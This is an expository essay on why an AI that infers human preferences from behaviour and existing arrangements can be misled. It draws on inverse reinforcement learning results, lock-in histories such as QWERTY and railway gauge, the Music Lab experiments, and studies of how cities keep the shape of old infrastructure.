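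But an AI that can adjust both the preferences and the decision process has too much freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour $\pi$:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The AI sees the person's behaviour and has to infer both their reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Any reward function will fit, because some planner would always turn it into exactly the behaviour observed. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

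The usual response to this kind of freedom is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They prove that three absurd explanations are then among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
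- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always fails.

Each explanation is little longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than that description. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person has the reverse preferences and a planner that pursues the reverse of any preferences it is given.

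The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their proofs also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

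They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand. Most people would guess that she wants the money, but they rely on assumptions about poker players that this one decision can't provide.

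Fairly modest assumptions may be enough to get around the impossibility result. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the AI already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The impossibility result doesn't obviously rule out either approach. In simulations, learning the person's biases helped somewhat, but the neural network used to imitate the person's planning was inaccurate enough to more than cancel the benefit. The researchers expected better networks to improve the results.

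### From one person to a society

Armstrong and Mindermann write about a single person, but their argument applies to a society with little change. The reward function becomes a list of everyone's preferences, and the planner becomes the whole process, including influence weights and switching costs, that turns those preferences into roads and laws. The absurd explanations also carry over. One is that nobody's wishes have any effect, and another is that society always gets exactly what it wants. An AI that leaves out history and power comes close to assuming the second.

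A society is harder to interpret than one person because people's choices depend on each other. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who can each hunt a stag or a hare. Suppose both hunt the stag. If an observer assumes that each hunter is doing the best they can, the observer learns that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to the hare, but nothing about how they would feel if both switched. In a city where everyone drives, each resident may likewise prefer driving while everybody else drives and the buses are nearly empty. Their driving doesn't reveal whether they would all be happier if most of them took the bus.

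People may also make lasting arrangements before they know what they want. An early motorway, for example, may reflect what residents wanted before any of them had lived beside one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best for the viewer, but not how strongly the viewer prefers it. Stronger assumptions about how the viewer chooses can let the observer learn that too. Strength of preference matters in the motorway example, where drivers outnumber neighbours two to one and removing the motorway is worthwhile only because the neighbours care three times as much.

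A society's values are easier to infer in one respect, because its decision process is partly public. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even when Alice's behaviour leaves her motives ambiguous, they might become clear if we could see how she decided. A city has council minutes, budgets and electoral rolls, which can show who had a vote on the motorway and what removing it would have cost. An AI would still need assumptions to interpret these records, such as that a councillor who voted against the road disliked it and wasn't just following the party. But those assumptions are much easier to check than assumptions about a process that left no record.

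Changes in conditions can also help reveal what people want. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games, even unlimited data on two players repeating the same strategies doesn't show what one of them wants precisely enough to plan against that player. The paper therefore has one player keep changing strategy to see how the other responds, as rangers might vary their patrols to learn what poachers are after. With this method, the loss from acting on the reward inferred after $K$ rounds falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

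An AI can't move a city's motorways to see how residents react, so it has to look for cases where something else changed the conditions. If an earthquake destroys a motorway, for example, the city can no longer keep the road by doing nothing. Its decision about whether to rebuild is better evidence of what it wants than its earlier failure to demolish the road, although the decision may still mostly reflect what the most influential people want.

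## When does lock-in hide what people want?

Demolishing a motorway costs about the same whatever other cities do with theirs, but some arrangements are hard to leave mainly because so many people share them. A driver who would rather keep to the other side of the road can't switch alone, and a typist who learns an unusual keyboard layout will struggle on everyone else's computer. In these cases each person's choice depends partly on what others have already chosen, so the fact that a million people use something may be much weaker evidence that they prefer it than it seems.

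### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Brian Arthur, 1989) models how lock-in happens. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the adopters prefer technology A by 4 points and half prefer B by 4, and that each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. If $n_A$ people have already adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, the next person faces these values:

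| Next person | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-lover | $4+n_A$ | $n_B$ |
| B-lover | $n_A$ | $4+n_B$ |

At first, everyone picks their favourite. But a B-lover does better with A once

$$n_A-n_B>4$$

Every later adopter then chooses A, which increases its lead. If the two types arrive in random order, and people pick their favourite when there is a tie, one of the technologies gets this far ahead after 25 adopters on average. If A does so after exactly 25, 15 people have chosen A and 10 have chosen B. After 10,000 adopters, A's market share is 99.9%, although half of the adopters are B-lovers.

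The winner is still some evidence of what people like. If 60% of adopters preferred B, A would win only about 12% of the time. A is therefore about 7.6 times as likely to win if 60% of people prefer A as it is if 60% prefer B. But that ratio is the same whether a hundred people have adopted A or ten million. An AI that counted every adoption as separate evidence of taste would become certain that almost everyone prefers A. An AI that knew the order in which people chose could learn a lot from the first 25 or so choices and should ignore the rest.

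The B-lovers who choose A have good reason to, since A's larger following makes it more useful to them. They would sincerely answer A if the AI asked which technology they wanted to use, but B if it asked which one they wished everybody used.

This kind of lock-in requires popularity to make a technology more attractive. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment of the same model, points out that when popularity makes a technology less attractive, the process never settles on one winner. Even then, market shares can be misleading, because they match tastes only if people don't care what others choose. Suppose each visitor to a beach makes it 1 point worse for the next. Neither of two beaches could get more than five visitors ahead, so both would end up about equally busy even if 60% of people preferred the same one.

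In the example so far, neither technology is better for everyone. Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed this research in 2008, also describes a version of Arthur's model in which everyone has the same tastes and they all end up with the worse technology:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
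| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. B still has no users when the next person arrives, so that person chooses A too, and so does everyone after them. The 91st adopter gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if everyone before them had chosen it. An AI would see 91 people each sensibly choose A, and could easily conclude that they would not want a world in which everyone used B.

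### What makes an arrangement hard to leave

The economic historian Paul David, who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, named three conditions for lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts of a system have to fit each other, as a typist's training has to fit the keyboard.
- **Increasing returns.** Each user gains when more people use the same thing.
- **Investment that is hard to reverse.** People have spent money or effort that would lose its value if they switched, such as the months it took them to learn to type.

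Puffert explains that hard-to-reverse investments create switching costs, while the other two conditions make gradual change impractical and sudden change expensive to organise. When all three conditions hold, an arrangement can outlast every object in it. Puffert contrasts this with ordinary sunk costs, which keep an outdated machine in use only until it wears out.

### The QWERTY dispute

David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, its designers were partly trying to stop the keys from jamming on an early kind of typewriter that soon disappeared. QWERTY then won because schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, gained only a small following, although experiments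 seemed to show that it was much better.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that David also repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on Dvorak would recover the cost within ten days of starting. If this were true, almost every office with a QWERTY keyboard would have been wasting money for decades.

Liebowitz and Margolis had already attacked the evidence for this in 1990, showing that the most impressive results for Dvorak came from dubious experiments. The experiments they considered more reliable suggested that retraining a QWERTY typist would never recover its cost, and the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6% at most. They also argued that typewriter makers competed hard on features and so probably adopted QWERTY because it worked well.

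Puffert thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about retraining but did not refute much of David's history. They argued that manufacturers *could* have trained typists on other layouts, but offered no evidence that any did while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Puffert also cites a higher estimate of QWERTY's disadvantage, about 10%, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. David replied in later papers that his critics had misunderstood the issue, since his main claim was that history mattered, not that anyone could profitably switch today.

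If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY's early success is evidence that it suited the typists of the time, whereas if David is right, it mostly shows which layout the schools happened to teach. But the two accounts hardly differ on what an AI should conclude from a QWERTY keyboard in an office today. Someone who loves QWERTY and someone who wishes they had learned Dvorak as a child will both use it, because neither would gain enough from retraining. The AI should leave their keyboards alone, but it should not infer that they prefer the layout.

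### Railway gauge

The history of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is less disputed. By Puffert's account, the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with these carts and kept their gauge when he built modern railways. One of these was the Liverpool and Manchester line of 1830, which many other countries copied. Stephenson's rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. In 2008 more than half of the world's railway routes still used Stephenson's gauge, although most engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

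Railways no longer use any of their original equipment, but they almost never replace all their track and all their trains at once, so new equipment has to fit the old. Each purchase of new track was therefore a choice between matching the existing gauge and making the railway unusable. An AI might wrongly conclude that a railway that has bought new track many times has also chosen its gauge many times.

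Other regions started with other gauges, so we can compare them. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, and in 2008 Australia and Argentina each still had three regional standards. Puffert finds that a region's gauge depends mostly on who built the first line and when, because later railways nearly always copied the lines they connected to. If gauges reflected what suited each place, they would instead follow differences in terrain and traffic. An AI that didn't know this history might see that Spain's gauge is wider than France's and infer that the Spanish prefer wider trains.

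Railways did sometimes change gauge. When long-distance traffic grew in North America, companies cooperated and soon settled on one gauge. Spain kept its own gauge as its trade with the rest of Europe grew, because converting would have cost an estimated $5 billion. These decisions are better evidence of preferences than the original choices of gauge but, like the survival of a motorway, Spain's decision gives only a bound. If its decision-makers compared costs and benefits sensibly, they valued a common gauge at less than $5 billion.

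The history of railway gauge also shows that a bad outcome can happen without a bad decision. Many early builders only wanted to connect nearby towns and did not foresee a continental network. Puffert blames the resulting inefficiency mainly on this lack of foresight, not on market failure.

### Harmless, regretted and remediable path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think that discussions of path dependence often mix up three claims of very different strength, which they call degrees. They illustrate the degrees with hypothetical histories of VHS, the winning format for home video recorders, and its rival Beta.

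| Degree | What happened | Hypothetical history of VHS | What survival reveals about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: harmless | An early choice lasted, but no alternative would have been better overall | The two formats were equally good | People lose nothing overall by keeping it, but may not prefer it to the alternative |
| Second: regretted | An alternative turned out to be better, but nobody could have known | Beta improved later in ways early buyers could not foresee | What people believed at the time, and that switching has not been worth its cost |
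| Third: remediable | People could have recognised and reached a better outcome, but did not | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did | Very little, and it may suggest the opposite of what people want |

An AI can't tell these histories apart by looking at a VHS recorder in a living room. It would need to know what people knew when they chose, what they have learned since and what switching would cost. The right response also depends on the history. If the path dependence is harmless, the AI can leave things as they are. If people regret the original choice but switching is too expensive, the AI should help them keep what they have and suggest the alternative when they have to replace the whole system anyway. If most people privately want Beta, telling them so might be enough.

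"Harmless" has a narrow meaning here, because Liebowitz and Margolis add up everyone's gains and losses. In the example of A-lovers and B-lovers, A's victory counts as harmless even though each B-lover would be 4 points better off if everyone used B. Puffert criticises the classification for leaving out this conflict between winners and losers, which an AI has to account for if it is trying to learn what each person wants.

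The real history of VHS may fit none of the three rows. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won because buyers wanted longer tapes, and early Beta tapes were too short for an American football game. If so, its victory is good evidence of what people wanted. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that makers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to win. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the size of VHS's victory exaggerates how much buyers preferred it.

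### Are lasting mistakes rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis say that the harmless and regretted kinds of path dependence are common, but they doubt that remediable mistakes last, mainly because a mistake that makes people poorer gives someone a chance to profit by ending it. In the version of Arthur's model where everyone ends up with the worse technology, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first 20 or so adopters, then raise the price once B had become the better product.

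This is a good argument about products whose owners can foresee how valuable they will become. In Arthur's model, neither technology has an owner. The argument also applies less well to street plans and laws, since nobody can buy the rights to a better street plan and sell it cheaply to early residents. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves note that the economist Thomas Schelling described people getting stuck with outcomes they knew to be worse, and that he presented these cases as examples of behaviour outside markets.

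They also count the effort of organising a change as one of its costs. If finding out what every owner of a video recorder wants would cost more than everyone would gain from switching to Beta, they conclude that switching isn't worthwhile. This is sensible advice for a government, but it makes their claim hard to refute, because a defender can count almost anything that prevented a change as a cost of making it.

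The strongest counterexample in Puffert's survey is the small coal wagon used on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1915, the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these wagons as "silly little bobtailed carriages." The historian Van Vleck defended them as a convenient way to deliver small loads, but another historian, Peter Scott, found that few customers benefited from small deliveries. Scott estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%.

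Many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and regulations forced the railways to carry them at set rates or pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Replacing the wagons was therefore unprofitable for the railways, even though it would have benefited the country. Britain replaced the wagons only after it nationalised the railways and the mines.

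Puffert thinks this case appears to meet the definition of a remediable mistake, but that this isn't quite clear because Scott did not calculate what changing the rules earlier would have cost. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that those costs might have outweighed the savings. Even so, an AI that saw the small wagons in 1930 and inferred that Britain preferred small deliveries of coal would have been wrong.

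Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that lasting remediable mistakes are rare, the status quo may still be a poor guide to preferences. Their argument shows at most that changing an arrangement usually isn't worth the total cost. Puffert gives the example of farmers choosing between chemical sprays and predatory insects that eat pests. Sprays drift from neighbouring fields and often make it impossible to use the insects, so a farmer may spray every year while wishing that the whole valley would stop. If persuading all the neighbours is too expensive, the spraying isn't a remediable mistake in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, but it is very weak evidence that the farmer likes spraying.

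### Music Lab

A historian can see only one outcome of a process like the spread of QWERTY. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) produced several outcomes of a single process in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

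The researchers randomly put about a fifth of the participants in an independent condition, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else joined one of eight parallel "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any large differences between them had to come from people influencing each other.

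*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song. In the second, each social world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and the chance was almost 50%.

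The same songs did better in some worlds than in others. The average song had about 2% of all downloads. According to figures in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a song's share differed between two worlds by 1.3 percentage points on average when the site sorted songs by popularity, compared with 0.4 points between two groups of people choosing independently. With the random grid, the difference was 0.8 points between worlds and 0.5 points between independent groups. Popularity was also more unequal in every social world than in the independent condition, so a hit's lead exaggerated how much more people liked it.

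Salganik and Watts measure a song's "appeal" by its share of downloads in the independent condition. In the social worlds, the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. "Lockdown" was 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another, Watts wrote in The New York Times in 2007. A song in the top five for appeal had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a social world.

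Salganik and Watts also measured how well appeal predicted each song's market share when the site sorted songs by popularity. Knowing every song's appeal reduced the prediction error by only 16%, compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, it reduced the error by 38%. The researchers suspect that success was more predictable there because these participants listened to about twice as many songs, so they missed fewer good ones.

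An AI learning from the status quo has to infer a song's appeal from its success. It could do this fairly well if it saw all eight worlds, because a song's average success across them was strongly related to its appeal. If it saw only one world, it would have trouble telling whether a song succeeded because people liked it or because it got a lucky start. An AI learning from cities or legal systems would usually have the same problem, because most of them have only one history.

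### A more stable sign of quality

The Music Lab data also contained better evidence of what people wanted than the download counts. Krumme and colleagues separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it after listening. A song's popularity affected whether people listened to it, but not the probability that they would download it once they had heard it, and Krumme and colleagues used this probability as a measure of the song's quality.

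They then built a simple model in which a song's title, position and download count determine how often people try it, and its quality determines how often they keep it. The model closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the original results. Much of what looks like imitation may come from the page's layout. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a later experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position mattered twice as much as social influence.

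An AI could apply the same idea elsewhere by giving more weight to what people do after trying an option than to how many people have it. For example, a library may lend one cookbook far more often than another because the first is shelved by the entrance. The proportion of borrowers who later buy their own copy is better evidence of whether they like the book.

This measure still depends on who is listening. The older participants in Salganik and Watts's third experiment downloaded 46 of the 48 songs less often after listening to them than the teenagers had. The measure also works best when people can easily try things whose value doesn't depend on other users. Someone who tries a Dvorak keyboard for an afternoon will type badly on it, and someone who tries a telephone that nobody else owns won't learn whether they would like a world with telephones.

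### Do good options recover?

If people keep better songs more often, those songs should gradually rise. When Krumme and colleagues simulated the experiment with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51 because people were finding better songs. But the worlds remained quite different, with about two-thirds of the original unpredictability. Salganik told MIT News that these long-run predictions were interesting and that he hoped someone would test them.

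In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings of songs partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs tended to recover their popularity.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, is more optimistic about recovery. His condition for a worse option A to stay ahead is

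$$P(\text{next person chooses }A)\;\ge\;\text{share of earlier people who chose }A$$

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A if left to themselves, but 95% of the first group happened to choose it. If the second group gives equal weight to its own taste and the first group's choices, about 55% of its members will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, so the third group feels less pressure to choose it, and A's lead keeps shrinking.

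In the original Music Lab data, van de Rijt found that in 15 of the 16 social worlds, the ranking of songs moved closer to the independent ranking between the first and second halves of the experiment. With the random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost as high as in a sample of people choosing independently. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because songs can end up in roughly the right order while their market shares still depend partly on luck. An AI could then learn which of two songs people prefer, but not how strongly.

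Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of options such as wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. The site falsely claimed that about 93% of earlier participants had chosen the option that fewer people liked. In all seven pairs, the better-liked option recovered and won.

In a smaller group of about 550 people, each person could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked, and so had no choice if both had picked the same one. Under this rule, the less-liked option took over in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt concludes that imitation alone rarely keeps a worse option in place, and that lock-in is more likely when people can't easily reach the alternatives or when an option's value depends on how many others use it.

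Both conditions are common in cities. A Music Lab visitor could try an unpopular song in a few minutes, but residents of a city built around a motorway can't try living in the city they would have had without it.

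## How long do cities keep the shape of their old infrastructure?

Some historical events come close to an experiment on what determines a city's shape. Sometimes the reason people settled in a place disappears while the city stays standing. At other times, a war or a fire destroys the city but leaves the advantages of its location intact. If a city's shape mostly reflected present conditions, the city would decline in the first case and recover in the second.

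### Cities where boats had to stop

In the early United States, most goods that travelled far went by water. Where rapids blocked a river, traders had to carry their boats or cargo overland, which is called portage. Since traders had to stop there, portage sites became good places to buy and sell. Richmond, Virginia, grew at the falls of the James River, where boats carrying tobacco from inland farms met ocean-going ships. Richmond is still a city, even though canals and railways removed the need to stop there in the nineteenth century.

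In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin tested whether this is typical. They used the fall line, a geological boundary in the southeastern United States that usually marks a river's last rapids before the sea. They counted every point where a major river crosses the line as a portage site, even if they couldn't confirm that anyone had traded there, because records are more likely to survive where a city did. They compared these sites with other places in the same river basins. The land changes gradually at the fall line, so it is hard to think of a reason other than portage for people to gather exactly where a river crosses it.

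In 2000, neighbourhoods within 15 miles of a portage site were about three times as densely populated as comparable ones elsewhere. With different controls and samples, the figure ranged from 2.3 to 3.1. The effect was larger where the river drained a larger area upstream, since more cargo would once have come down it. Augusta, Georgia, which has a large area upstream, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which is at the falls of a much smaller river. An AI that had only a modern map might mistake this effect of past trade for a preference for living near rapids.

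Bleakley and Lin found no sign that the pattern is fading. The average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% in 1930. But the density of portage counties relative to other counties was almost 1.6 times as high in the late twentieth century as between 1790 and 1870.

### Old buildings or other people?

One possible explanation is sunk costs. Earlier residents paid for houses, roads and railways, and later residents may have stayed to use them. In that case the city should slowly shrink as these things wear out, until its population depends only on its present advantages.

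The other explanation is increasing returns, in which a place attracts people and businesses because others are already there, much as each adopter of a technology in Arthur's model made it more attractive to the next. Two sites with identical land could then stay at very different sizes indefinitely, and an old portage could determine which one became the city. In this explanation, the original buildings matter only because they brought people together, and the city can outlast them.

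Bleakley and Lin compared portage areas with others of similar density to see which explanation fits better.

| If old investments keep the city going | What the data show |
|---|---|
| It should decline relative to similarly dense places | Portage counties have grown at about the same rate since around 1930 |
| It should have more old housing | In 1990, under 15% of homes in portage counties were over 50 years old, against 20% elsewhere |
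| It should have too many homes for its population, and they should be cheap | The number of homes, rents and house prices are all within about 2% of those in similarly dense places |
| It should have unusually many roads and railways | It has about 17% more interstate highway and 20% more railway, but both differences could be due to chance |

The housing evidence is convincing, but the transport estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable surplus. Bleakley and Lin also acknowledge that a large asset they didn't measure could be keeping these cities in place. Still, the results fit the second explanation better.

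If that explanation is right, the size of Richmond is good evidence that people want to live near other people, but very weak evidence that they want to live at the falls of the James River. Most residents might be just as happy if the whole city stood forty miles away, but none of them can choose that, because anyone who moved alone would leave the city behind.

### Los Angeles after the streetcar

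The same thing can happen within a city. In the 1890s, Los Angeles County began building an electric streetcar network that became enormous. Its main investor, Henry Huntington, also sold land, and a streetcar line made the land beside it more valuable. Residents began switching to cars in the late 1910s, and the city tore out the last rails in 1963. But Brooks and Lutz (2019) found in *Vestiges of Transit* that the streetcars' influence on where people live had not weakened since.

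*Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, published in Zócalo Public Square, measures the distance from each of Los Angeles County's 2.3 million properties to the nearest defunct streetcar line. Places less than half a kilometre from a line are more than twice as densely populated as places two kilometres away. The difference in density between places 0.3 and 2.7 kilometres from a line was about 3,000 people per square kilometre in both 1940 and 2010. Because the whole county filled up in the meantime, the difference is now proportionally smaller, but it has clearly outlasted the streetcars.

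Huntington may have built lines through places that were attractive anyway. Brooks and Lutz found that features of the location, such as distance to a major road or a modern transit stop, explain only about a third of the higher density near the old lines. Surviving old buildings don't explain the rest, because buildings put up after 1963 are also denser near the lines, and by just as much.

Zoning rules, which set what owners may build on each plot, allow 25% more homes on residential land near the old streetcar lines than on residential land farther away. When Brooks and Lutz control for zoning, almost all of the difference in density between properties near the lines and those farther away disappears.

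Los Angeles adopted its first general zoning code in 1922, after the streetcar lines were built, and allowed more construction near them. Brooks and Denoeux (2021), in *What if you build it and they don’t come?*, explain why this is common. Rules that force people to tear down their buildings rarely get support, so a city that introduces zoning in a built-up area mostly permits what already exists. For example, a block of flats from 1910 might stand beside a streetcar stop, and a house from the same year a kilometre away. The new code allows flats on the first plot and a single house on the second. If both buildings burn down in 1970, the first owner can build flats again but the second can build only a house, even if both would now prefer flats. The code therefore preserves the streetcar's effect on the city, although nobody chose that outcome.

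This doesn't prove that zoning causes the density. Brooks and Lutz acknowledged in Zócalo Public Square that zoning may only follow what residents and builders would do anyway. About 30% of properties now have a different designation than in 1922, so the code hasn't simply been left alone, although these changes were unrelated to distance from the streetcar. Dense areas may also stay dense because shops and residents benefit from each other. In the published paper, Brooks and Lutz conclude that regulation and this clustering probably reinforce each other.

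The zoning code and the buildings both partly reflect Huntington's decisions about where to run streetcars, so either way the code does not independently confirm what an AI infers from the buildings. Similarly, the city plan did not independently confirm what an AI would infer from the motorway.

### Why new options may not help

Offering people something different can show whether they want it, but a city's old infrastructure can also affect how they respond. Bogotá opened a network of fast buses with their own lanes in 2000, and Jakarta did the same in 2004. Seven years after each network opened, more than one in four people in Bogotá used the buses, but fewer than one in twenty did in Jakarta. An AI might conclude from this difference that people in Jakarta dislike buses.

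Brooks and Denoeux suggest that the difference goes back about a century. Bogotá had an extensive streetcar system, which left it with dense neighbourhoods, wide streets and shops within walking distance. Jakarta had one line, and developers built much of the city later for people with private vehicles, so fewer residents can easily walk to a stop. This is a hypothesis, and the two cities differ in many other ways. For example, Jakarta's bus lanes often fill with other traffic. But the Jakarta route that seems to work best closely follows the old streetcar line, on a road that is wider because of it.

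### What comes back after destruction

Another test is whether a city regains its old pattern after a disaster. If it does, present causes may be enough to explain the pattern. If it doesn't, the old pattern probably depended on the city's history.

Davis and Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*. The cities' populations returned to their pre-war trends in about two decades, as Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes. If a city's size depended mainly on its history, a heavily bombed city should have fallen behind for good. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically recovered even its particular pre-war industries. They concluded that lasting features of each location determine where people concentrate, while the benefits of density help determine how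 strongly.

This can be consistent with the portage results, although it seems to contradict them. Bleakley and Lin point out that natural conditions vary more across Japan than across the flat parts of the United States they studied. People will return to the same places if only a few are suitable for a large city, but a small historical advantage can determine where a city grows if hundreds of places would do equally well.

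Bombing also leaves much of a city's history in place, since people still own the same plots and remember where everything was. The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima and spared its outskirts, but the centre regained its pre-war structure within five years. The centre may have been the best location, or each shopkeeper may have gone back because they expected the others to. Either would produce the same recovery, so the return of an old pattern doesn't show that people would have chosen it on empty land.

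A city's failure to recover can also be ambiguous. Bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's did, but those in East Germany did not. East Germany also had a new political and economic system, so present conditions had changed along with the buildings.

A longer interruption can remove the memories and expectations as well. After the western Roman Empire collapsed, towns largely disappeared from Britain but survived in France. The economists Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch found that medieval towns in France were more likely to stand on Roman sites, while towns in Britain more often grew up in new places with better access to water transport. Brooks and Denoeux cite this work as showing that Roman roads led to poorly placed French towns until 1800. The medieval French had more to lose by moving because they already had working towns, so staying doesn't show that they cared less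 about trade by water.

The Boston fire of 1872 shows that buildings can be out of date even when the city is in the right place. The fire destroyed much of the business district, which the owners then rebuilt. Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston found that the resulting rise in land values was about as large as the value of all the buildings that had burned. This is partly because an owner gains less from a new building when the neighbours still have old ones. Each owner therefore had good reason to wait, until the fire made them all rebuild at once. An AI looking at Boston in 1871 would have seen hundreds of owners choosing to keep their old buildings, and might not have guessed how much they would gain by replacing them together.

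Together, the Japanese and Boston cases suggest that an AI should consider each layer of a city separately. A good location can keep attracting people after a disaster, even if nobody would choose to put up the same buildings there again.

### How much do historical accidents cost?

The Boston result suggests that accidents of history can be expensive. Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, tried to estimate their effect on the whole United States, using data from 1800 to 2000. In their model, people choose where to live, taking some account of their descendants, and the productivity of place $i$ in period $t$ is

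$$A_{it}=\bar A_{it}\,L_{it}^{\alpha_1}\,L_{i,t-1}^{\alpha_2}$$

Here $\bar A_{it}$ covers whatever makes the place productive apart from its population, $L_{it}$ is the number of workers there now, and $L_{i,t-1}$ is the number fifty years earlier. The exponents $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how much present and past workers affect productivity. How pleasant a place is to live in depends on its present and past population in a similar way.

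They estimated $\alpha_1$ at 0.19, which means a place with 10% more workers is about 1.8% more productive, other things being equal. The estimate of $\alpha_2$ was close to zero. But having had 10% more workers fifty years ago makes a place about 3% more attractive to live in, perhaps because those workers left houses behind.

Allen and Donaldson then paired places that had similar populations in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and simulated 100 alternative histories. In each one, a virtual coin toss decided whether the two places in a pair swapped their underlying productivity for that one period. Everything else stayed the same. For a typical place, a swap that made its population 10% smaller in 1900 left it about 4% smaller in 2000.

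Whether such accidents have permanent effects depends on exactly how strong these influences are. With the best estimates, every simulated history eventually led to the same distribution of people, and the effects of the swaps had almost vanished by 2500. But when Allen and Donaldson raised $\alpha_2$ from −0.041 to 0.045, the histories ended in three different distributions. Near the top of the plausible range, they ended in eight, and average welfare was almost twice as high in the best as in the worst. The twofold difference is therefore consistent with the data, but it isn't the most likely result.

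### Why wartime spending changed less

The surge in US federal spending during the Second World War, a real and enormous shock, had much smaller long-run effects. Spending rose from about 10% of national income to over 40%, then fell back within a few years. Bartelme, Li and Velasquez (2025), in *Initial Conditions and the Big Push*, followed the counties that received large military supply contracts, most of which lasted less than a year. Counties that started with little manufacturing gained people and factory jobs that were still there decades later, but in counties that already had a lot of manufacturing, the gains almost completely disappeared.

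Bartelme and colleagues built on Allen and Donaldson's model but changed how a place's size affects its productivity. Allen and Donaldson assume a constant elasticity, so the same percentage increase in workers always brings the same percentage gain in productivity. With an elasticity of 0.2, each doubling adds about 15%, whether a place grows from 500 workers to 1,000 or from 500,000 to a million. In the version of Bartelme and colleagues' model that best matched the wartime evidence, the elasticity is also about 0.2, but only between roughly 250 and 1,500 manufacturing workers. Outside that range, extra workers don't affect productivity.

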